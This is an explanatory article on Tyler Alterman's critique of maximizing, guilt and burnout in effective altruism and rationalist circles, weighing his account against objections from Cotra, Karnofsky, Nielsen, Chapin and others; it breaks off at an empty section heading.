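# Tyler Alterman's critique of maximization, scrupulosity and burnout in effective altruism and rationalist culture

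## Who Tyler Alterman is and how he came to his criticism

Tyler Alterman is a writer and community organizer who helped build the effective altruism movement in the 2010s, burned out, and later criticized how its most committed members treat themselves. He thinks that people who value themselves only as tools for doing good, an attitude he calls "instrumentalism", will damage themselves and their work.

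Effective altruism, or EA, is the project of using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and the movement of people who give money, choose careers and run organizations with that aim. Much of their effort goes to global poverty, farmed animals and risks to humanity's long-term future. The rationalist community is a related network, centered on the website LessWrong, whose members try to improve their reasoning. Many people belong to both communities, and people from both have worked on the dangers of AI. Alterman published his main essay, "Effective altruism in the garden of ends" (2022), on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. When he also posted it to LessWrong, he remarked that the most "hardcore" effective altruists he knew had typically started out as rationalists.

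Much of the debate concerns opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up by spending a resource. A donor who gives $1,000 to a weak charity gives up whatever the best charity would have done with the money. Few people object to applying this idea to donations. Maximization extends it to a whole life by requiring every use of time, money and attention to do the most good available, so an evening with friends counts as a loss if something else would have done more good.

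Scrupulosity is an obsessive worry about being morally bad, which a person temporarily relieves by making or obeying rules. In everyday use, the word means little more than a strong tendency to moral guilt. The 2019 EAGxBoston talk *Scrupulosity* describes it as a matter of degree, and a disorder only when it causes distress and interferes with a person's functioning. Burnout is lasting exhaustion and loss of motivation after prolonged strain. The essay *My Model Of EA Burnout* attributes burnout in EA to people working for years to satisfy the values they think they should have while neglecting the ones they actually have. The author's own true values include the wellbeing of others, along with beauty, comfort and excitement. This account is close to Alterman's diagnosis of himself.

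### Career

Alterman came to EA through philosophy. He had researched cognitive science at Yale and the University of Chicago and worked as a graphic designer, and by his own description he was a romantic soul, absorbed in art and friendships. In 2013 he went looking for a way to make a difference. As he told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Communities of belief vs. communities of chemistry (with Tyler Alterman)* (2024), he listened to all the recorded university courses on ethics he could find and settled on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. He then asked whether anyone was living by it and found that effective altruists were. A few weeks later he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where more of them lived than anywhere else.

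He helped build the movement. He and Kerry Vaughan created EA Global, its conference series, which grew out of a smaller summit that Leverage Research had started. As Director of Growth at the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford organization that supports the movement, he helped student groups get started. He also cofounded the Pareto Fellowship, EA Ventures (a forerunner of the grant-making body EA Funds), and a campaign to get people to eat less meat. His last such venture was Reserve, a startup he cofounded to earn money to give away.

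Alterman left Reserve when he could no longer work. By 2024 he had recovered, begun writing a novel, and cofounded Fractal University, an experimental school in New York. There he helps teach a course on "identity play", in which students practice being someone else to get past what they take to be their own limits.

### Burning out in two stages

In Alterman's account he went wrong twice, and his later argument leans mostly on the second time.

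It began with a blog post that proposed counting prices in dead children. If a charity could save a child for about $800, then a laptop at that price cost one child's life. Alterman had little money but plenty of time, so he applied the calculation to his hours. He thought he could raise $800 in about two hours, the length of a film, and concluded that watching a film let a child die and made him a murderer. Applying the calculation to time makes it far more demanding. A donor can give away a share of income and be done, but by this calculation every waking hour could save half a child, so the obligation never ended. The calculation also treats every hour as if it were as productive as his best ones, with no allowance for tiredness.

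Alterman started working 12 to 14 hours a day, weekends included. He gave up art, live music, old friends, girlfriends, phone calls to his mother and the hope of becoming a father. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he described an ordinary day. He did jumping jacks as soon as he got out of bed, then sprinted up a steep hill, because he had read that cardio was the best exercise for mental work. After a meal designed for health, he worked in 25-minute blocks for about 14 hours, and he tried to find others who would do the same. By then he believed that a friendly superintelligent AI could cure diseases and solve food shortages, so any delay in building one would lead to deaths, and he thought wasted minutes could mean millions of them. He used to imagine everyone he loved dying in an engineered pandemic to make the danger feel real.

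For a while this worked, at least by his own standard. He told Greenberg that he had gone "a very productive form of insane", and he thinks the regime made him good at his job. He wrote to the blogger to ask for a sequel about the opportunity cost of time, which might push other people to work harder. The blogger declined and warned him that nobody can be fully effective all the time and stay sane, but Alterman, then 24, did not listen.

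After a couple of years his energy began to fail. A friend of Elon Musk told him that even Musk made time for fun, and when Alterman read about other high achievers, he found that many had led full lives, with hobbies and romances. He decided that he had overlooked an ordinary human need. He returned to films, poems and friends, but only on the condition that they made him more productive. He went to bars if he was with allies. He found a girlfriend who was also an effective altruist, and they spent their evenings on strategy for the long-term future. When he danced, he looked for ways to absorb important ideas through it. When he played the card game Magic: The Gathering, he had to learn some principle of strategy that he could apply to his work. He compared all this to refilling a health bar in a video game, and sometimes imagined the sound of the bar.

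It failed. The activities that had once restored him no longer did, and he felt worse than when he had gone without them. He says they had worked only because he did them for their own sake, and he could no longer enjoy them while checking what they would yield. Alterman then became severely depressed, with periods of despair, and spent most of his time from 2018 to 2021 in bed. He tried the standard treatments, including therapy, medication, exercise and meditation, but was afraid they might work, because if he recovered he would have to go back to being an instrument. He says he was finally helped by the thought that he wanted to help people and nothing outside him required it, which made helping one of several things he cared about.

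Alterman's story fits his explanation but does not rule out others. A simpler one is that anyone who works 14-hour days for years is likely to break down, whatever the philosophy behind the hours. His evidence against this has to come from the second stage, when pleasure and company returned to his life but did not restore him, which is what one would expect if the attitude was doing the harm. But he does not say how far his hours fell in that period, and loss of pleasure is also one of the main symptoms of depression, so a depression already under way would have felt much the same to him.

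A reader of the essay pointed out that Alterman had also suffered from a mysterious gut condition in those years, which could be a rival explanation for his collapse. Alterman replied that his burnout and disabling depression came about nine months before the gut symptoms, and that his doctors said such symptoms very often follow severe stress. He granted that the illness then made his suffering much worse. His working theory was a loop in which "maximizing" caused stress, stress upset his gut, and this caused more suffering. If his dates are right, the illness cannot have started the collapse, though it may partly explain how long and severe it was.

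### The record

The 2022 essay, a memoir that also makes an argument, is the fullest statement of his view. He wrote it for a contest for criticism of EA. *Announcing a contest* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022) invited critical work of almost any kind, from fact-checking to philosophy, with $100,000 planned for prizes and a deadline of 1 September. Alterman spent six months on the essay, rushed the end to meet the deadline, and asked readers to take it impressionistically because he knew the logic was incomplete. He believed that his experience was common among the most devoted effective altruists, but he presented this as his impression and made his advice to the movement conditional on it being true.

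Alterman's forum comments are short and scattered, but they contain many qualifications that summaries of his view tend to omit. In one, he admits that his position "often goes out the window" when he meets extreme suffering face to face. Around the time of the contest, he asked which critiques had produced large and tangible changes in EA, and whether a critique needed a prestigious champion before anyone acted on it. In another comment, he urged the organizers to compile a list of the best existing critiques because entrants would otherwise repeat old points. The newest comments on a later copy of his forum profile are still replies to the 2022 essay, so he does not seem to have continued the argument there.

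The interview with Greenberg came out on 26 September 2024, two years after the essay. It repeats most of the story and adds the order of events. Alterman burned out first, when his body "started rebelling" against the way he treated it. His intellectual disagreements with the movement came much later, after he had begun to recover. Because he burned out while he still believed in EA, he is a more credible witness to what the work was like for a believer. But he worked out the cause of his illness afterwards, and the interview doesn't independently confirm the essay, since both rely on his memory. In the interview he is also more willing to put part of the blame on his own temperament.

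The text of very few of his posts on X, formerly Twitter, can be traced. The one most relevant to his role as a critic dates from 5 April 2022, judging by the number in its link, shortly after *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* was drawing comments in late March. Only his own summary of the post survives, in the forum comments. According to that summary, he thought it was "really hard to critique EA in a way that EAs will find convincing". The reasons he gave in the post are unknown. He also ran a poll asking whether people would want to rescue a drowning child if they had no duty to. The essay reports that 96 percent of 697 respondents said yes, while the figure in the interview is "something like 98%". He has backed away from some of his other posts. He regretted the overbold tone of a thread about founding a "village", and he removed from the essay a link to his writing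 on depression because its suggestions were speculative and meant for a niche audience.

With so few sources, it is easy to credit Alterman with things he did not say. A reader, not Alterman, likened maximizing processes to cancer in a line beneath the essay. The word "scrupulosity" does not appear in the essay, the interview or his replies to the essay's readers. He writes about obligation and the fear of being a bad person, which others might well call scrupulous, but he does not claim to have the clinical condition in any of these sources.

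### His stance towards EA

Alterman has not renounced effective altruism. In a forum comment written before the essay, he objected to being listed among people who do not get along with it. He wrote that he shared the broad philosophy but disliked a set of cultural tendencies that made the movement "a non-sufficient vehicle" for that philosophy. He thought a growing number of formerly hardcore members felt the same, and added that this might just be what happens when any movement grows or ossifies.

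His view had changed little by September 2024, the latest record of it. He told Clearer Thinking that he still believed in the "raw philosophy" of effective altruism, so he was unsure whether to say he was no longer an effective altruist, but that he did not identify with the movement. He was still good friends with dozens of its members and often talked to them weekly.

Effective altruists themselves distinguish between a philosophy and a movement. *"Big tent" effective altruism is very important (particularly right now)*, another forum post, argues that EA should be held together by its method, careful reasoning from evidence about how to do "the most good we can", rather than by agreement on particular conclusions. Speaking to Greenberg, Alterman used the looser phrase "doing good better", which implies improvement but no maximum. But he also said that when he tries to do good, he wants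 to do it as effectively as possible. So he still uses the EA standard to choose among ways to help, but no longer uses it to decide how much of his life to spend helping.

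## His argument against a duty to maximize, and the objections

Alterman blames his collapse on a philosophical mistake. He had assumed that some authority outside himself required him to help as much as he could, and in the 2022 essay he explains how he stopped believing this.

### From duty to desire

Alterman used "obligation" to mean a demand that would make him a bad person if he failed to meet it. Because of opportunity cost, this demand covered everything beyond what he needed to survive. He owed all of it to whatever would do the most good, because otherwise people would suffer and die.

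He then asked where the demand came from. He imagined himself as a management consultant with sunglasses and a Ferrari who gave nothing away, and wondered who or what would declare him a bad person. He did not believe that a god had commanded him to give or that physics required it. Society also seemed an unlikely source, since he ignored plenty of its norms and many people in 2013 found effective altruism weird or repellent. He made the last point more sharply when he told Clearer Thinking that the movement needs to exist because society does not tell people to save distant children.

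The philosopher Peter Singer asks readers to imagine a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passerby could save at the cost of some expensive shoes. Singer argues that anyone who must save this child must also pay to save children far away. Alterman took the duty out of the story by imagining that the universe had declared him good whatever he did, and asked himself whether he would still want to rescue the child. He found that he would, and decided that he had been using obligation as a "whip" to make himself do what he already wanted to do. From then on, when he heard that one is obligated to help, he took it to mean either that someone wanted him to help or that he wanted to.

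Alterman argues that if helping is a desire, it has no priority over his desires for love, music and dancing. He writes that calling the others lesser is like calling it more urgent to eat well than to sleep well. He quotes a friend, the philosopher Jesper Östman, who reasons that morality matters to us only because we care about it. We care about other things too, so a rational person should try to make all of them go well.

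But a duty could have a source other than God, physics or society. Singer's argument relies instead on consistency. People already judge that they must save the child in front of them, and distance seems a poor reason to judge differently about a child far away. In the interview, Alterman raised a version of this reply on behalf of his younger self, who would have said that nearly everyone agrees death and suffering are bad and that it hardly matters whether one says "want" or "should". Alterman accepted this, but he also cared about other things. His conclusion therefore rests mainly on his having several values, and much less on his failure to find a source for the duty.

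### What a film costs

If two hours of Alterman's fundraising saved a life at $800, his time was worth $400 an hour. Saving a life now costs more. GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, puts the average cost at between $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for malaria nets (*Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025). A cruder calculation gives a similar figure. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the $427 million it directed to programs in 2025 will save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life, though that money may include grants meant mainly to improve lives.

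| Cost of saving a life | Hours of fundraising at $400 an hour | Lives lost per two-hour film | Lives saved per 14-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| $3,500 | 8.75 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| $5,500 | 13.75 | 0.15 | 1.0 |

Alterman would now have to skip between four and seven films to save one child. But skipping a film every week for a year would still save about 8 to 12 lives, and he would not be free of the duty even if saving a life cost $50,000. Only a limit on how much he owes could free him, and cost-effectiveness estimates cannot set that limit.

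These figures are also much less reliable than the reasoning he based on them. GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally. Older, lower figures often had worse problems. In 2011, GiveWell found that errors in one published estimate it had relied on had put the figure off by a factor of about 100 (GiveWell, 2017). Charities also tend to quote the price of an item, such as a malaria net, as the price of saving a life, although most children who receive a net would have survived without it.

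Even a good average cost per life saved can mislead a donor. GiveWell (2021) gives the example of a charity whose first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each, while the next $2 million saves 250 at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000 per life saved. Donations also displace one another. If someone gives $50 to a program that GiveWell was about to fund, GiveWell can spend its own $50 elsewhere.

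Large funders add to this effect. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced the new money on behalf of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures. GiveWell funds the most cost-effective opportunities first, so it expects a rapid increase in funding to make later grants less cost-effective. Nobody can therefore point to a child who died because Alterman watched a film. The $800 he might have raised would still have done some good, but less than it would have without the other funding.

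Two of his other assumptions are weaker still. The donors he persuaded might have given the money anyway, and he would eventually have run out of acquaintances with $800 to spare. Calling himself a murderer also assumes that letting someone die is as bad as killing them, which many people who accept the arithmetic reject.

### What the poll can show

Alterman acknowledged that his poll about the drowning child had a biased sample and imperfect wording. Taken at face value, the 96 percent who answered yes suggest that most people would want to save a child in front of them even if they had no duty to, as he had noticed in himself.

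But the pond is an easy case, with one child in plain sight and only one sacrifice for the rescuer to make. Singer's argument is meant for cases where people lack the wish to help. If people wanted to help distant strangers as much as they want to save the child in the pond, most would already be doing so. A respondent could sincerely want to save any child they passed and have no wish to give up films for good.

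In the essay, Alterman imagines being good whatever he does, while in the interview he describes a world without the obligation. These are different suppositions, because people can feel sure that they are decent and still think they must repay a debt. Removing the threat of being bad therefore does not remove the duty, but Alterman's definition of obligation conflates the threat with the duty.

About 28 people in the poll did not say yes. A reader of the essay asked whether someone who doesn't care about morality has no obligations. Under Alterman's translation, we can tell such a person only that other people want them to help.

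### Greenberg's valuism

Alterman recommends Spencer Greenberg's writing on this question to moral anti-realists, who think there are no moral facts independent of what people value. Under Greenberg's own philosophy, which he calls Valuism, people should work out their intrinsic values, the things they care about for their own sake, and then act effectively on them.

In a post on the EA Forum, Greenberg and Ace argue that nobody values only the total of happiness minus suffering. They ask whether the reader would let a loved one suffer terribly for a 1 percent chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. The trade makes one person suffer and spares 1.01 people on average, so a strict utilitarian should take it, but most people would not. Greenberg and Ace add that people who deny their other values can burn out, and they link to Alterman's story as an example. They also think most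 anti-realists who say only utility matters are being incoherent. They ask what it means to say that one "should" put utility above everything else one values if there is no objective moral truth. More than half of the effective altruists who answered a Twitter poll by Greenberg were not moral realists.

A commenter objected that philosophers have answers to this. Some hold that there can be real "oughts" even if these are only attitudes in people's minds. Others argue that welfare may dominate the decisions of someone with many values, because there is so much of it to gain. Greenberg replied that the post was about what effective altruists actually believe, and that few of those he had spoken to relied on such answers. That is a fair defense, but it narrows the conclusion to the claim that many people hold the view without a good argument for it, and such an argument may still exist.

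If anti-realism means that no fact requires people to maximize, it also means that no fact requires them to balance their values. A person who reflects and finds that they want the impartial good above all else, whatever they have to sacrifice, has made no mistake by Greenberg's standard, though Greenberg doubts that human brains work like that. Alterman accepts something similar, saying in the interview that people who discover they value art do not have to act on the discovery, because "there's no should there".

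### Impartiality, unequal impact and the "trick"

One forum reader thought Alterman's earlier view was right. The reader argued that a person's own experiences deserve no more weight than anyone else's, so Alterman's joys have value, but pursuing them is rarely the best use of his time. On this view, rest and pleasure are concessions that a committed altruist makes to keep working. The reader accepted that pleasures lose their magic when people value them only for their results, and so recommended a kind of self-deception in which people get lost in the moment and think about the larger plan later.

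Alterman replied that his other ends were no lower than his wish to help, since both came from the same "value function". This answers the suggestion that pleasure is a baser motive, but it does not settle how much weight pleasure should get. Concern for strangers can come from a person's own psychology and still be an equal concern for everyone, and someone with only that concern would have no reason to favor their own pleasure. Alterman therefore has to say that he also cares about his own life in particular. The reader took this to mean putting some of his own experiences in a "superpriority" above other people's. Both suspected that they had reached a fundamental disagreement, and neither gave the other much reason to change their view.

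Another reader brought up an argument from an earlier forum debate that some options may do hundreds of times as much good as others, while lives differ far less in fun or friendship. Suppose one job scores 100 for impact and 5 for personal happiness, and another scores 1 and 10. Someone would prefer the second job only if they valued a point of happiness about 20 times as much as a point of impact.

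Alterman did not take up the numbers, but his comparison with eating and sleeping suggests a reply. Adding up points treats values as interchangeable, but extra food does not make up for lost sleep. If a good life needs some minimum of friendship, impact cannot replace it. Above that minimum the objection still has force, but it bears much more on which job to choose than on how long to work each day. One career may do a hundred times as much good as another, but the difference between the sixtieth and seventieth hours of work in a week is not that large. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and choose a cause with great care while still making time for things like going to the movies.

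Alterman also thinks that people often become more useful when they stop treating everything as a means, and he says he does his best work on things he enjoys for their own sake. A sympathetic reader said this seemed a bit like "a trick". The promise of more impact appeals to people who put impact first, but to pursue other ends for their own sake, they have to accept that they might do less good. Alterman replied that the promise had helped him show his "optimizer-self" how it was undermining its own values. He later told Greenberg that he would start with this instrumental argument because his younger self would not have listened to any other. His philosophical argument doesn't depend on the promise, since a wish to help that ranks equally with other wishes will sometimes give way to them. Some people who follow him may then do less good, and his argument implies that this could be fine.

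### Cotra's defense of guilt

Ajeya Cotra's *The missing mood about EA guilt*, which was online by April 2026, poses the hardest challenge to advice like Alterman's. Cotra, an effective altruist known for her forecasts of AI progress, does her work out of moral obligation. She feels guilty when she falls short and does not want to become someone who wouldn't feel that guilt.

She points out that everyone agrees some choices call for guilt, such as hitting one's children or stealing from customers. Anyone who wants effective altruists to stop feeling guilty therefore has to say openly that failing to do the most good with a career is not such a choice. She credits the economist Bryan Caplan with doing so. He prefers moderate moral standards that people enforce strictly to very high ones that they enforce loosely. Most advice against guilt, in her view, avoids the question by talking about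 motivation. As a comparison, she describes an atheist whose friend, a Catholic priest, feels guilty about lust. The atheist can help the priest keep his vow or tell him that Catholicism is false, but it would be ridiculous to coach him on balancing his wish for sex against his wish for celibacy. It also doesn't help to say that most people never take on such duties, because most people never enlist in the army either, and a deserter can still have reason to feel guilty.

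Alterman passes her main test, because he attacks the morality itself. But his attack reaches too far. If God, physics and society supply no duty to skip films, they also supply no duty to refrain from hitting a child, and translating every "ought" into somebody's wish removes both duties. Cotra is an anti-realist who still feels guilt, though she admits that she does not "totally get it", and Caplan is a moral realist who rejects the extreme demand. A view about moral facts evidently does not settle how much a person owes, so Alterman needs a separate argument against the duty to maximize. His best one is that this duty crowds out other things people care about and eventually wrecks them.

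Cotra disputes the second half of that in her own case. She thinks that without a sense of obligation she would have avoided ambitious and frightening work and chosen something much more relaxed. She also doubts that Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, or the antislavery Quaker John Woolman would have done more if they had felt less obligated. But she grants that some effective altruists would have more impact with less guilt, and that there is probably a case that the standard hardcore view of morality is deeply wrong-headed. She expects whatever replaces it to have a place for guilt too.

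### Karnofsky on the dangers of maximizing

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded GiveWell, made a case for moderation that does not depend on a theory of guilt. He published it during the contest for which Alterman wrote his essay, but did not enter because he was a funder of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that maximizing one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea for anyone unsure they have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximize "good", but they cannot reliably define or measure it, and they disagree about it. Some think that a future with more people is better, and others think nearly the opposite.

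He also worried about maximizers' character. He thought the community would be noticeably dishonest if even 20 percent of the movement's utilitarians decided that their theory permitted deception. Determined maximizers might also make bad friends, unwilling to do anything inconvenient for a friend in need. Alterman's memoir describes similar behavior. In his hardcore years he sometimes misled people for the greater good, and he sought out people whom he cared about only for their talents, money or connections.

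An obvious reply is that a competent maximizer would see all this and be honest and loyal, because those habits do more good in the long run. Karnofsky mostly agreed about the habits, but he doubted that the argument was compelling enough to make everyone keep them, and a minority who didn't could do great damage. A goal can also become harder to achieve when many people adopt it. He thought most effective altruists avoided these dangers because they were reasonable people with mixed values who acted less like maximizers than they talked. A commenter thought he had the pressures backwards, because most of them, including the wish to be liked and to live a normal life, already push people towards moderation. The commenter concluded that the movement must also take care to remember what is important about maximizing.

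Unlike Alterman's argument, Karnofsky's can persuade someone who believes in a duty to do the most good, and it does not depend on the maximizer becoming ill. But it helps less with the film, because a person can be honest and kind to friends and still work far too many hours.

### If there is an emergency

Alterman's practical case assumes that improving the world is a long-term effort. In a footnote, he concedes that it may not apply to people who expect a catastrophe soon, and that they might still endorse burning out the most dedicated. In 2022 he did not believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, would arrive within a few years. If he did, he wrote, he might still want people to support each other in living full lives, because short deadlines would demand a lot of trust and coordination, but he called this a big "might".

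Alterman knows this objection from experience. In the interview he imagined telling an aid worker in a war zone to take a few days a week off for movies, and the aid worker swearing at him. He had lived in that state every day. He also accepts that scarcity changes priorities. He would put off an art project if a friend he rarely saw were stranded in Berlin for one night, and he would give up sleep to look for food if it ran out. But he argues that nobody can keep making such sacrifices indefinitely, because a forager who never sleeps stops finding food. He told Greenberg that even ten years is too long for anyone to work "like a dog" every day, and that leaders who collapse let down everyone who depends on them.

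Ten years now looks long by some forecasts. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Alterman kept up his regime for a couple of years before his energy failed. His experience therefore doesn't show that people can't sustain such an effort for that long, and for someone sure of the shortest forecasts, his point about endurance loses most of its force.

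Few people should be that sure the important period will be short. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. If a sprinter does a year and a half's work each year for two years and then collapses for good, they complete three years' work in total. A steady worker who does one year's work each year would complete two years' work if the important period lasts two years, but 14 if it lasts until 2040. If those are the only two possibilities, the sprinter does more on average only when the chance of the short period is above about 92 percent. That threshold is lower if the collapse is temporary or if work counts for far more when time is short. It is higher if the hardest decisions come after the powerful systems arrive, when exhausted people would be least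 able to make them.

A short deadline does not affect Alterman's philosophical argument in the same way, because an emergency does not create a duty to maximize if there was none before. But an emergency can change what he most wants to do, as it would with the stranded friend. Someone who cares deeply about preventing a catastrophe might choose two very hard years for that reason. Alterman's view allows this and denies only that a person who chose otherwise would be bad.

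## Whether the communities cause guilt and burnout

Most of the many people who have read the arguments that moved Alterman did not end up spending years in bed. The ideas may harm anyone who fully believes them. Effective altruists and rationalists may also have unwritten norms that turn a reasonable idea into a punishing one. Or the movement may attract people who would have driven themselves just as hard for some other cause. All three explanations may be partly true, but they predict different things. If the ideas cause the harm, a believer who never meets another effective altruist should suffer too. If the norms cause it, that believer should be fine among more relaxed people. If temperament causes it, leaving the movement should not help much.

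### Alterman's own answer

When Greenberg asked whether philosophy or social pressure had driven him, Alterman said it was more the philosophy. He said on Clearer Thinking that people could see he was pushing himself too hard and, if anything, encouraged moderation. The blogger who had expressed prices in dead children refused to write the sequel Alterman wanted. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, had written that people might need things like movies to feel inspired for their work. Alterman could think of few cases of anyone in the movement writing that people should give such things up.

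But Soares's advice resembles the attitude Alterman adopted in the second stage of his burnout, when he allowed himself pleasures for the sake of his work. Alterman now calls that attitude "poisonous". He had received the advice to slow down, but in a form that still treated impact as the overriding goal.

Other people encouraged Alterman. Two fellow "hardcore" effective altruists, both of whom work on AI safety, gave him the idea of "Terminator-like focus", after the single-minded machine in the films. People in his circles often said they were trying to save the world. In the essay he also admits that he looked down on effective altruists who made art, played video games or cooked elaborate dinners as not serious. A newcomer who met him in those years would have felt pressure from him, though he says he mostly did not feel that kind of pressure himself.

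Alterman also blames his temperament. As a graphic designer, he had joined the Type Directors Club, worked on design all day and studied street signs for inspiration. He thinks people who commit that hard are more likely to get hurt in any group with a toxic element, and that effective altruism attracts them.

Alterman's most specific complaint concerns Leverage Research, the organization whose summit grew into EA Global. He was already ill when he tried a few of its experimental therapies. He found the techniques impressive and still uses many of them, but their aim was to remove psychological blocks to working on the world's biggest problems. He was already afraid to recover, and he says the culture behind the therapies made his problem worse. The essay originally said that Leverage had rented him a cheap room. He later clarified that he paid for the room with part of his salary from Paradigm,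 a Leverage affiliate that had incubated his startup. All this happened after his collapse, so it cannot explain how the collapse began.

By then he also had nobody to confide in. He had lost touch with his old friends, and his new friends were all colleagues. He believed their work was saving lives, so by his own reasoning, taking up their time would make him a murderer. He stopped seeing therapists because they treated his altruism as the illness. A community can do this kind of harm because its members' friends are also their coworkers, even if it doesn't urge anyone to overwork.

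Physical illness further complicates the story. Alterman burned out about nine months before his gut condition began, but the reader who had asked about the illness suggested that maximizing and the gut condition might each have caused some of the suffering. Alterman does not dispute that. In the interview he added that his symptoms disappear when he plays a character in immersive theater, which he offers as part of a "crackpot theory" of psychology. This suggests that his state of mind affects his gut, but it does not show how much each cause contributed to his lost years.

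### The misery trap

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2022), an outsider who admires many effective altruists, puts most of the blame on the movement's central idea. He took the phrase "misery trap" from a Twitter exchange in which one person said that bad effective altruists get caught in such a trap. An effective altruist answered that this was a flaw in those people, not in EA.

Nielsen disagrees. He argues that the instruction to do the most good has no stopping point, so a person who takes it seriously can either accept everything that follows and be miserable, or keep adding exceptions. He thinks the exceptions are stressful too, because each person has to set limits alone while a whole community and its organizations send clear messages about how much good that person could be doing.

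His examples resemble Alterman's film. Nick Cammarata, a former effective altruist, recalled that in early 2016 his inner voice turned the price of a dinner into a fraction of a life he could have saved. Most of the effective altruists he told found this reasonable. Julia Wise, an early member, decided as a young woman that it would be immoral for her to have children, and the decision made her miserable. In the grocery store she would ask herself whether she needed ice cream as much as a poor woman needed a vaccine for her child. She and her husband eventually set a budget for giving, treated the rest as their own money, and had a child.

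Wise suspects that being satisfied with her life makes her more useful to the world. Nielsen thinks usefulness is the wrong reason to have a family or eat ice cream. He believes people should care for their children because they are supposed to, and that a principle about doing good needs other, equally clear and strong principles to limit it.

Wise's husband, Jeff Kaufman, replied on the EA Forum that the problem dated from early EA and had mostly gone away. He doubted that many effective altruists would now call Cammarata's death counter reasonable. He said he would tell anyone who described it to him that it makes people miserable, adds very little to their donations and greatly reduces their likely long-term impact. He noted that Nielsen's examples were at least five years old. He and Wise now had three children, he added, and had not had serious conflict over such choices for more than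 ten years.

This is a fair objection to Nielsen's examples, and it also applies to Alterman, who joined in 2013 and was bedridden from 2018. But other effective altruists answered that the improvement was smaller than Kaufman thought. One argued that people who justify pleasures by their results end up with "anti-burnout" ice cream, or even an "anti-burnout kid", and still wonder whether they are weak for needing them. Another, writing anonymously, said that new members still have to work through the same stages, though perhaps faster. This person had given up money, time, relationships and other careers before getting through them. The same writer used the term "EA bycatch" for people who convert to the cause, fail to find a way to have much impact, and cannot get back what they gave up.

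A reader later thanked Alterman for an essay that had ended eight months of self-loathing in 2022. In Rethink Wellbeing's *We gave EAs 6 extra impactful hours per week*, an advertisement for a 2026 therapy program, staff say they still often encounter an aversion to self-care among effective altruists. Because they are recruiting for the program, this is weak evidence of how common the aversion is. The title is more telling because it presents therapy as a way to get more done.

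One forum commenter who accepts almost all of the philosophy still hesitates to spread it. In principle the philosophy corrects itself, since a demand that burns people out does less good and so no longer applies. But the commenter asked how anyone could know a demand was too great before burning out. Although the movement's leaders stress mental health, in the commenter's experience serious young people often absorb the ideas without the caveats. Those with something else to rely on, such as a religion, a different intellectual tradition or friends outside the movement, seem to do far better.

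An evolutionary psychologist thought Nielsen was treating an ordinary stage of learning as an illness. The psychologist had watched many students and colleagues despair when they took in what evolution implies about human motives, then recover over several years. On this account, a moral view should hurt more because it shows people the gap between what they do and what they could do. This may well describe Wise, who recovered, but it is less comforting for the anonymous writer, whose losses were permanent.

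### Norms that nobody writes down

Sasha Chapin, a writer with many friends in both communities, thinks the damage has mostly social causes. Members gain status by appearing to live up to norms that he considers good, such as being curious about beliefs or trying to have a positive impact. Insecure people who depend on the group then go further than anyone asked, until they feel guilty about small departures from the norms even when they are alone. They often end up obeying a vague sense of the group's taste, which can be much stricter than its stated values. A few rationalists told Chapin that they felt they shouldn't make weird art. He pointed out that Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist writers, had written a fantasy novel for fun, but this did not persuade them.

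Chapin thinks a norm has turned toxic when people can justify a pleasure only in the group's terms. He once heard a rationalist ask a motorcyclist whether he rode as an experiment in social status. Alterman fits the description closely, since his dances were about important ideas and he spent evenings with his girlfriend on strategy. Chapin's account casts some doubt on Alterman's claim that philosophy drove him more than pressure, because people who have absorbed a norm this thoroughly will experience it as their own conviction. But Alterman says he found utilitarianism first and then went looking for people who lived by it.

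Chapin suspects these groups are less toxic than average and says he writes about them because he knows them best. He also allows that a few people are happiest when they devote themselves almost entirely to a group's principles, and Cotra, who defends her own guilt, might be one of them. Readers on the EA Forum debated one of his examples, the norm that people must reject beliefs they cannot justify. One thought rejecting such beliefs was the point of rationality. Another replied that an expert mathematician may correctly sense that a proof works before being able to show it, and that someone who rejected every such hunch could hardly act.

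Alterman makes a similar point about rationalists, whom critics compare to Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*. Rationalists answer that emotion is rational when it helps people reach their goals. Alterman told Greenberg that this was a good defense "in theory, but not in practice". Friends he introduced to rationalists said afterwards that they could not have a normal conversation with them, because the rationalists seemed to check every remark before making it. Greenberg suggested that many rationalists, like himself, are analytical by nature. If so, this is another trait that people bring to the community rather than acquire there. Stilted conversation is also much less serious than burnout.

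Some of the readers who recognized themselves in Alterman's essay described norms like Chapin's. One said she went from being quirky and happy to being an "eager optimiser" and then to being depressed. She remembered puzzled people asking why she would study anthropology purely out of interest, and telling her that self-care matters because it makes people productive afterwards. She cut ties with the community, though not with individual friends, and still sometimes ran from its events in a panic. Another reader had never believed in obligation, and thought this had kept him from going deeper into EA. Even without a duty to maximize, he picked up a constant fear of human extinction from well-meaning friends, and it left him unable to feel safe.

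A 42-year-old reader had the opposite experience, and had never found anything on the EA Forum or the careers site 80,000 Hours as hardcore as Alterman described. The reader took the Giving What We Can pledge to give away 10 percent of one's income and never thought of giving more. On a minimum wage, with a new baby and a lot of ramen for dinner, the reader wished the pledge made allowances for low earners. But the strain was financial and had a known limit, and the reader did not describe feeling like a bad person.

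### Neglected values or anxious rules

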